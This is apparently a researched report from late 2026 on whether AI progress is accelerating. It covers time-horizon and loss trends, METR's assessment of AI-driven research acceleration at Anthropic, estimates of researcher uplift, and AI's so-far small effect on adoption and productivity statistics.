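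The factor of seven is largely due to slow progress in the years before the break. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are about a year apart in Epoch's data, and the pace in 2026 is only about twice that. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a possible explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have released a backlog, in which case the new pace won't last. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks any alternative should have to explain the change better.

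In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in December with the loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Most of the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024 seems to have come from changes at that stage or in how models are run, so it might not have shown up in a loss curve.

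The measures also conflict for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index of METR's shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which affects the indexes but not the loss. They present this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than METR's usual reports.

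### Performance on real work

The tasks that researchers give AI during their own work often lack the clear instructions and automatically checkable answers of benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

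These results are much worse than METR's measurements would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon, whose success rate falls as slowly with task length as Opus 4.6's, should complete about 80 percent of three-hour tasks. Part of the difference comes from how people count the hours. A researcher who knows the company's code may need three hours for something that would take one of METR's contractors a day or more. Scoring also contributes, since METR has found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

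Lee expects such differences to matter more as AI takes on work that lasts weeks or months. Workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change along the way. People may also disagree about whether finished work was done well. Employers already struggle to judge human workers in these situations, so the abilities evaluators can measure may diverge further from the ones people care about.

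### Naam's argument

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's success on the companies' own work. Naam calculates that the extrapolated horizons are many times too long. The comparisons below all use an 80 percent success rate.

| Extrapolated horizon | Relative to OpenAI's real-work horizon | Relative to Google's |
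|---|---|---|
| For the same models, estimated from their index scores | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| For the best models on September 1, 2026, estimated from index scores (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect. Evaluators need tasks they can score mechanically, which excludes much of the messiness of real work.

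Naam discusses the objection that the index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The 26.7-hour estimate is especially doubtful because METR itself had put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour in February. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach just under 4 hours by September, or about 19 times OpenAI's figure. Todd inferred a longer horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos in April, which at the same rate would reach about 15 hours by September, or about 75 times OpenAI's figure. Both gaps are smaller than 133 times but still large.

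Others object that some of the tasks people give AI may be impossible. This matters more at 80 percent success than at 50, because the 80 percent level allows fewer failures and impossible tasks could use up most of them. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's 46 percent and Naam's 12 minutes would give an 80 percent horizon of about half an hour on the remaining tasks. If 15 percent were impossible, it would be about 50 minutes. The correction is large but doesn't come close to making up the difference.

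The choice of success level has a larger effect. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Recent models have a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks, which is nearly twenty times longer. Redwood Research estimated a much smaller gap, with horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies a third to half as long as on METR's. The gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore poorly measured.

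Naam's claim that growth is slow is also less secure than the claim about the gap. Raising success on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23 to 46 percent takes a threefold to sevenfold increase in the 50% horizon, depending on how gradually success falls as tasks get longer. Over seven months, the horizon would have doubled every two and a half to four and a half months, about as fast as on METR's tasks. This comparison assumes that researchers gave the agents similar work in March and October, and they may not have. Both findings could also be right if agents improved quickly at longer tasks but still failed too many short ones for the 80% horizon to rise.

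Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's post uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR had to redact the most compelling evidence from its report on Anthropic. Naam criticizes the company for this and asks it to release comparable data. Until it does, the argument applies mainly to OpenAI and Google, two of the three leading American developers.

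### What "twice as fast" means

Each measure's recent pace divided by its earlier pace is the number of years of progress, at the earlier pace, that now happen in one year, but the numbers refer to different things.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Years of progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 3.6 months | 1.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
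| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | 7.1 |

For time horizons, "twice as fast" means half the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. One that doubles every three and a half months grows 11-fold in one year and 116-fold in two.

On the Epoch index, a doubling of the pace means the best models gain the same number of points in half the time. Four points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the index and the time horizon describe much the same change and should not count as independent evidence for it. Neither measures how much more useful a model becomes with each point or doubling.

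Loss can't keep falling at a constant rate, because no model can predict text perfectly. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in about five years. Each further reduction should become harder as loss approaches its minimum, so a constant rate of decline would require faster progress in training methods or computing power. A slower decline therefore wouldn't prove that progress had slowed.

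OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but two results are too few to show whether progress is speeding up. The rate can double only once more before it nears 100 percent. The ratio of successes to failures has no upper limit, and it rose 2.9-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If it keeps rising at that pace, agents will complete about 71 percent of such tasks in May 2027 and 87 percent by the end of that year.

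## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

More chips, more staff or one good idea could make benchmark scores rise faster, so a faster rise doesn't show that AI is helping to build AI. The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the published version.

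### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR got more access than it had expected but didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

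Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of their case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
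|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including private evidence | about 2 (1.3–3 plausible) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how far apart two strong models are on the index. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration.

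METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' models a poor comparison.

The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. METR dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and no longer fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the same pace before and after, which one could still argue for using public models alone. But Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison.

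### How much of the increase came from AI

METR's subjective guess is that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI contributed 80 percent of the extra progress, it alone raised the pace 1.8-fold. If the causes multiply, AI raised the pace by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

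So far, AI mainly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Working alone, AI was not yet producing major advances in the core of model training, but researchers saw early "signs of life" there.

METR said it had seen but could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

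METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment on the most important question. It disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. It could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

The exact number matters because one of Anthropic's commitments depends on it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognizes "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when AI abilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97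 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

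The first step concerns algorithms. Effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, so its exponential growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose algorithms used to supply a share *f* of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total growth rate requires algorithms to improve

1 + 1/*f*

times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if *f* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

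In the second step, Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labor when the amount of experimentation stays the same. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The third step accounts for easy discoveries running out. Faster progress uses them up faster, so a constant uplift can't sustain the new pace. Cotra concludes that after several months the uplift needs to be above the 4 to 9 range, "maybe" about 10.

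How much higher the labor uplift must be depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research inputs (people and experiments combined) had roughly tripled each year. If that growth was just enough to sustain the old pace of progress, then doubling the pace requires inputs to grow ninefold a year. With experiments still growing at the old rate, the labor uplift has to triple every six months, so an uplift of 4 becomes 12 after half a year. At three times the old pace, an uplift of 9 becomes 81 over the same period. Nobody reports anything like 81, so algorithmic progress has probably sped up less than threefold, or only very recently, or ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as this calculation assumes.

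The table shows how much the 4-to-9 estimate, before easy discoveries run out, depends on the other assumptions.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| The overall pace doubled | it rose 1.3-fold | 2–3 |
| | it rose threefold | 16–25 |
| AI caused the whole increase | it caused 80% of the extra progress | 5–7 |
| Algorithms supplied half to two thirds of past growth | they supplied one third | 16 |
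| Labor and experiments matter equally | labor has 55% of the weight | 3.5–7 |
| | labor has a third of the weight | 8–27 |
| More labor can partly make up for a shortage of experiments | it can't | no uplift is enough |

METR's two findings would be hard to reconcile if the last row were correct. If experiments strictly limited the pace of progress, AI assistance could not have doubled it unless it also made each experiment more informative or cheaper to run.

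A tenfold uplift here means a bigger gain than ten times as many staff would bring, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold uplift as one where a company would be equally happy with its present situation or with no AI but staff who do four hours of everything, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that level with Mythos.

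### What the companies count

Anthropic has published more figures about AI's role in the company's research than METR could, but each measures something easier to observe than the pace of progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A high share doesn't necessarily mean faster development, because engineers could take as long to check Claude's code as they would to write it themselves. The share also can't rise much further, so it will be of little use for measuring acceleration from now on.

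The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out by how much. In the simplest model from Kwa (2026), a researcher who used to spend a share β of the time coding, and now produces *M* times as much code with no help on anything else, has an uplift of

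*M*^β

With *M* at 8 and β at one half, that is 2.8. The result hardly depends on how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. When they are hard to substitute, code output can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. When they are easy to substitute, researchers spend more of their day coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output.

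The eightfold figure is less reliable, because AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Under that assumption, Kwa's more detailed model puts the uplift at around 2. People also write code they would once have considered not worth the effort. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram every dependency in a project, and to redo all of a project's statistics as a single check. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

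The broadest indicator is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research work that Claude leads, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

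Grading errors alone can't easily explain such a steep rise, but the level is open to doubt because Claude did the grading and the sample misses work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation about which project to drop. If people still make the most important decisions, AI could lead a quarter of the work but contribute less than a quarter of the progress.

Two of Anthropic's tests show how uneven the gains are. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. To test judgment, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to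 the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Polls are the quickest way to estimate how much AI helps, and they give the highest figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In October, employees answering informal polls with emoji reactions estimated an average 12-fold uplift from the best internal model. Cotra notes that this is close to the required tenfold uplift, but METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

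The reason for caution is a randomized controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, so the two groups of tasks would be alike on average and a difference in time would show the effect of AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

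Inexperience with AI tools explains part of that error, and both the tools and their users have since improved a lot, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026. The misjudgment matters more, because people can't observe how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may remember the typing they avoided better than the time they spent waiting, reading and correcting.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses new data on how AI speeds up developers. Kwa writes that a further trial became impractical because AI was so useful that developers were reluctant to work without it. The developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse to take part, or to withhold the tasks they want its help with, so a trial will tend to understate the effect. Such trials are the best check on self-reports, and they have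 become harder to use as the reported gains have grown.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers more careful questions in a survey between February and April. The survey separated *speed*, how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, from *value*, how much more useful a person's work had become. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a huge gain in speed, but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

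The median estimate was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for a year earlier and predicted 2.5 times for a year later. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

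Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and criticized the number of respondents, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Running Cotra's first two steps in reverse makes all these estimates comparable with METR's result. The figures in the last column are based on the earlier assumption that algorithms supplied half to two thirds of past growth, and are not adjusted for easy discoveries running out.

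| Estimate | Labor uplift | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4–2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Kwa, coding at Anthropic | 2.5 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Informal poll at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2–2.6 |

Kwa's estimate dates from July and leaves out any help with thinking, writing or analysis, so the uplift in October could have been higher. Still, only the least rigorous of the four estimates implies a doubling. Either AI at Anthropic became several times more useful between spring and autumn, or the true acceleration is in the lower part of METR's range. Many people would have guessed the lower part before the assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

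### What companies could report instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that rely less on impressions. Some track automation itself, and others track whether people can still oversee the research. The paper recommends combining them, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. The table lists seven of the measures, each with one way it could mislead.

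| Measure | Sign of automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | scores rise | test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | falls faster each year | more staff or a lucky idea could have the same effect |
| Researchers' time, logged by software | shifts from coding to checking | people may spend the saved time on things of little value |
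| Number of human researchers | falls | a company may hire more people because each achieves more |
| Use of computing power | more goes to running AI on internal work | heavy use may produce little |
| Computing's share of research spending | rises | experiments may simply have become larger |
| Actions AI may take without approval | the list grows | a careless company may permit too much |

Headcount shows why the combination matters. A fall would suggest that AI is replacing researchers, but an Anthropic employee credited hiring with much of the acceleration there, so AI's contribution can grow even as staff numbers rise.

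Anthropic itself proposes measuring the share of research that AI performs, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to IT之家, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators track such numbers, which would help because a company that reports on itself can choose what to count. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would address Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, though an industry total could hide one company that is far ahead.

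Outsiders can also look for a speedup in public discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compiled records of these up to August. People and AI were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before, but optimizations, which probably resemble AI research more closely, had not accelerated dramatically. Companies may be keeping such improvements secret.

### Will the acceleration compound or fade?

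Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build the next AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the evidence similarly and cites a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it might have missed.

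People who expected the acceleration to fade had mostly pointed to computing power. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had gained speed by putting ever more computing power into reinforcement learning, which can't continue once it takes up a sizable part of their budgets. In November, however, time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. Todd had also wondered in the spring whether the apparent speed-up reflected a single data point or an unsustainable jump in computing power. For Anthropic, the additional internal models make the single data point a less likely explanation, and METR's finding on training compute counts against the jump in computing power.

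A more serious reason to expect the speedup to fade is that easy discoveries run out. Suppose AI has raised algorithmic progress to 2.5 times its old pace and then stops getting more useful, while the numbers of people and experiments keep growing as before. If research inputs triple every year, algorithmic progress falls to 1.25 times the old pace within a year. AI has to keep becoming more useful to sustain the speedup, and it has to do so faster than discoveries get harder for the speedup to compound. This is the *r* condition again, applied to a company where people still do part of the work.

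Holding algorithmic progress at just twice its old pace requires the labor uplift from AI to triple every six months, and the indicators conflict on whether it is growing that fast. The uplift reported in Anthropic's polls rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, which is nearly fast enough, but the two polls asked different people in different ways. Respondents to METR's survey, most of whom don't work at AI companies, expect their gain to grow only from 2 to 2.5 in a year. Code merged per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so growth slowed from 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold a quarter. Kwa points out that the last figure may cover only the first half of the quarter, which would make the slowdown smaller.

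Anthropic expects gains to compound while people continue to choose research directions and judge results. It considers a stall unlikely, but it has already run into the kind of limit Amdahl's law describes. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic has since added an automated Claude reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Choosing among ideas is harder to hand over to Claude, because it may take weeks to learn whether an experiment was worth running.

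## How fast is AI changing work and the economy?

Outside the companies that build it, AI has spread quickly but has so far had little visible effect on official economic figures. In one survey, about two-fifths of Americans said they use AI for work, yet American output per hour grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average since 1947. The clearest change in employment is that companies are hiring fewer young people for the jobs AI can do best, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

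### Who counts as a user

Published AI adoption rates for 2026 range from about 20% to nearly 90%, because the sources cover different groups and define adoption differently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of the best-known figures. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of employers whether they used AI in any part of the business during the past two weeks. Ramp, which runs corporate cards and bill payments, counts the businesses in its data that paid for an AI product in a given month. The consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organizations regularly used AI for at least one function. More than a third of those people worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

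| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that use AI regularly, according to McKinsey's respondents | nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |
| French firms with 20 or more employees that use generative AI | 67% | February–April 2026 |
| American businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Americans who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
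| American firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 |
| American firms using AI, each counted equally | just over 21% | April–June 2026 |
| Americans' working hours assisted by generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 |

The French figure comes from a survey by Genre and Parpais (2026) for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. The figure for individuals comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

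The Census figure is low largely because a shop with five employees counts as much as a company with 5,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Ramp's figure is higher partly because its customers are not typical American businesses. It also includes unused subscriptions, though it misses free tools and any that a company buys through another payment service.

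More people reported using AI for work than the employment-weighted figure can account for. Unless the surveys reached different kinds of people, some employees must be using AI at firms that report no use. Managers may not know that their staff use free chatbots, or may not think this counts.

Changes in survey questions can also look like growth. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function, so figures from before and after are not comparable. Under the old wording, Allen reports, adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, a pace that would double it every 16 months. Under the new wording, it rose from 18 percent to just over 21 percent in roughly five months, a pace that would double it in about 22 months.

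Businesses expected only a modest increase in AI use. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent said in the months to May that they would be using AI six months later. Such expectations used to be too optimistic but have become fairly accurate. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reports that businesses in 2023 expected the share of AI users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, a little over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

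Ramp's data show a similar slowdown. The share of businesses paying for AI nearly doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026, when it reached 50.4 percent, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). Over the next six months it rose by only 5.5 percentage points. Ramp explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that it now focuses on how much businesses spend because the share using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". Its own figures don't support that reason, although spending is more informative than a count of users.

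### Many users, little use

TechInformed, citing Ramp's summer data, reports that the median business that pays for AI spends $12 per employee a month. Among the top 1 percent of spenders, the median is $7,401, or about $89,000 a year, which is as much as many employees earn. Each business counts as one adopter, even though the median one has probably bought a few subscriptions and a top spender may have handed whole jobs to AI agents.

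AI has gained users faster than personal computers or the internet did. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41 percent of the people in Allen's survey data used generative AI for work. But trying a chatbot costs nothing, so the share of working hours spent using AI would be a fairer comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor use an estimate of that share for August 2024 in their case for slow diffusion, but the estimate is now old. The measure is also harder to interpret now that AI agents can work alone for hours, because an agent may do a day's work while the employee spends ten minutes giving instructions.

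That estimate still indicates the rough size of the gain. Suppose AI assisted 3.5 percent of working hours, and each assisted hour of work would have taken 80 minutes without it. Without AI, the same work would have taken 1.2 percent more hours, so AI would have raised output per hour by 1.2 percent in total since people began using it. If AI assisted 0.5 percent of hours, the low end of the range, the gain would be 0.2 percent. The current gain may be several times larger, but even a total of 4 percent, spread over four years, would add only one percentage point to yearly growth.

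### The latest productivity figures

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent from July to September 2026, the highest rate since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. Productivity here means output per hour worked in businesses outside farming.

| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
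| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% |

One quarter's figure is weak evidence of the trend. The Bureau converts it to an annual rate by assuming that the same growth continues for four quarters, which also multiplies any error by about four. The revision from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, made within five weeks, therefore reflects a change of only about 0.3 percent in the quarter's output per hour. The strong quarter also followed weak ones, since growth between October 2025 and March 2026 must have averaged only about 1.3 percent for the whole year to come to 2.4 percent.

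The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises older figures. In a release early in 2026, it put productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. It must have lowered that estimate since, because otherwise 4.9 percent would not be the highest since 2020. In the same release, it reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

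Growth since 2019 has clearly been faster than in the previous twelve years, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth in the earlier period was also unusually weak, so the increase is mostly a return to the long-run average.

Total output is growing at an ordinary pace as well. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, above the government's first estimate of 3.4 percent. Over the whole year, output in businesses outside farming rose by 2.6 percent. Output would have to grow by 19 percent a year to double in four years, the first milestone in Christiano's test of takeoff speed.

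How soon such statistics could reveal AI's effect depends on its size. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year is 1.5 points above or below its trend, and that these deviations are independent. Averaging over *n* years reduces the typical error to 1.5/√*n*. For a rise in the trend to stand out, it should be at least twice that error:

*n* = (2 × 1.5 / rise in growth)²

A rise of three percentage points in annual growth would stand out in official figures after one year. The half-point rise Cowen expects from AI would take 36 years to distinguish from no gain.

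### AI use and data centers

Building data centers adds to output even if nobody benefits from the AI that runs in them. Messer (2026), the founder of an AI company, notes in the *Fortune* commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centers, chips and power in 2025. That is about 1 percent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Messer argues that growth would look even weaker without this spending.

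How much the spending adds to growth depends on how much it increases. Spending that stayed at $300 billion would add nothing to the next year's growth, while a $150 billion increase would add up to half a percentage point. The actual contribution is smaller because many of the chips come from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. A $10 billion order of imported chips raises both investment and imports by $10 billion, which leaves GDP unchanged.

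The Bureau's figures for output per hour don't separate the effect of AI use from the effect of this investment. Output per hour rises when people work better, but also when they have more equipment or when activity shifts toward industries with high output per worker. Total-factor productivity, which adjusts for the amount of equipment, would exclude some of the direct effect of the building boom, but it still wouldn't show how much of the rest came from AI.

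Businesses increased output in the third quarter without adding hours, and employers created only 63,000 jobs a month. Mutikani suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the weak job growth. But productivity is output divided by hours, so it rises whenever output grows and hours stay flat, whatever the cause. The share of output paid to workers also fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Replacing people with machines would lower this share, but so would higher profit margins at companies that hardly use AI.

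Surveys give some direct evidence of benefits. In France, 31 percent of the firms using generative AI told Genre and Parpais that they had already seen productivity gains. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on earnings. Neither figure measures how large the gains were or accounts for what would have happened without AI.

### The productivity J-curve

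In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up about a decade later. Messer thinks AI is going through the same delay and cites an explanation that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve in 2021.

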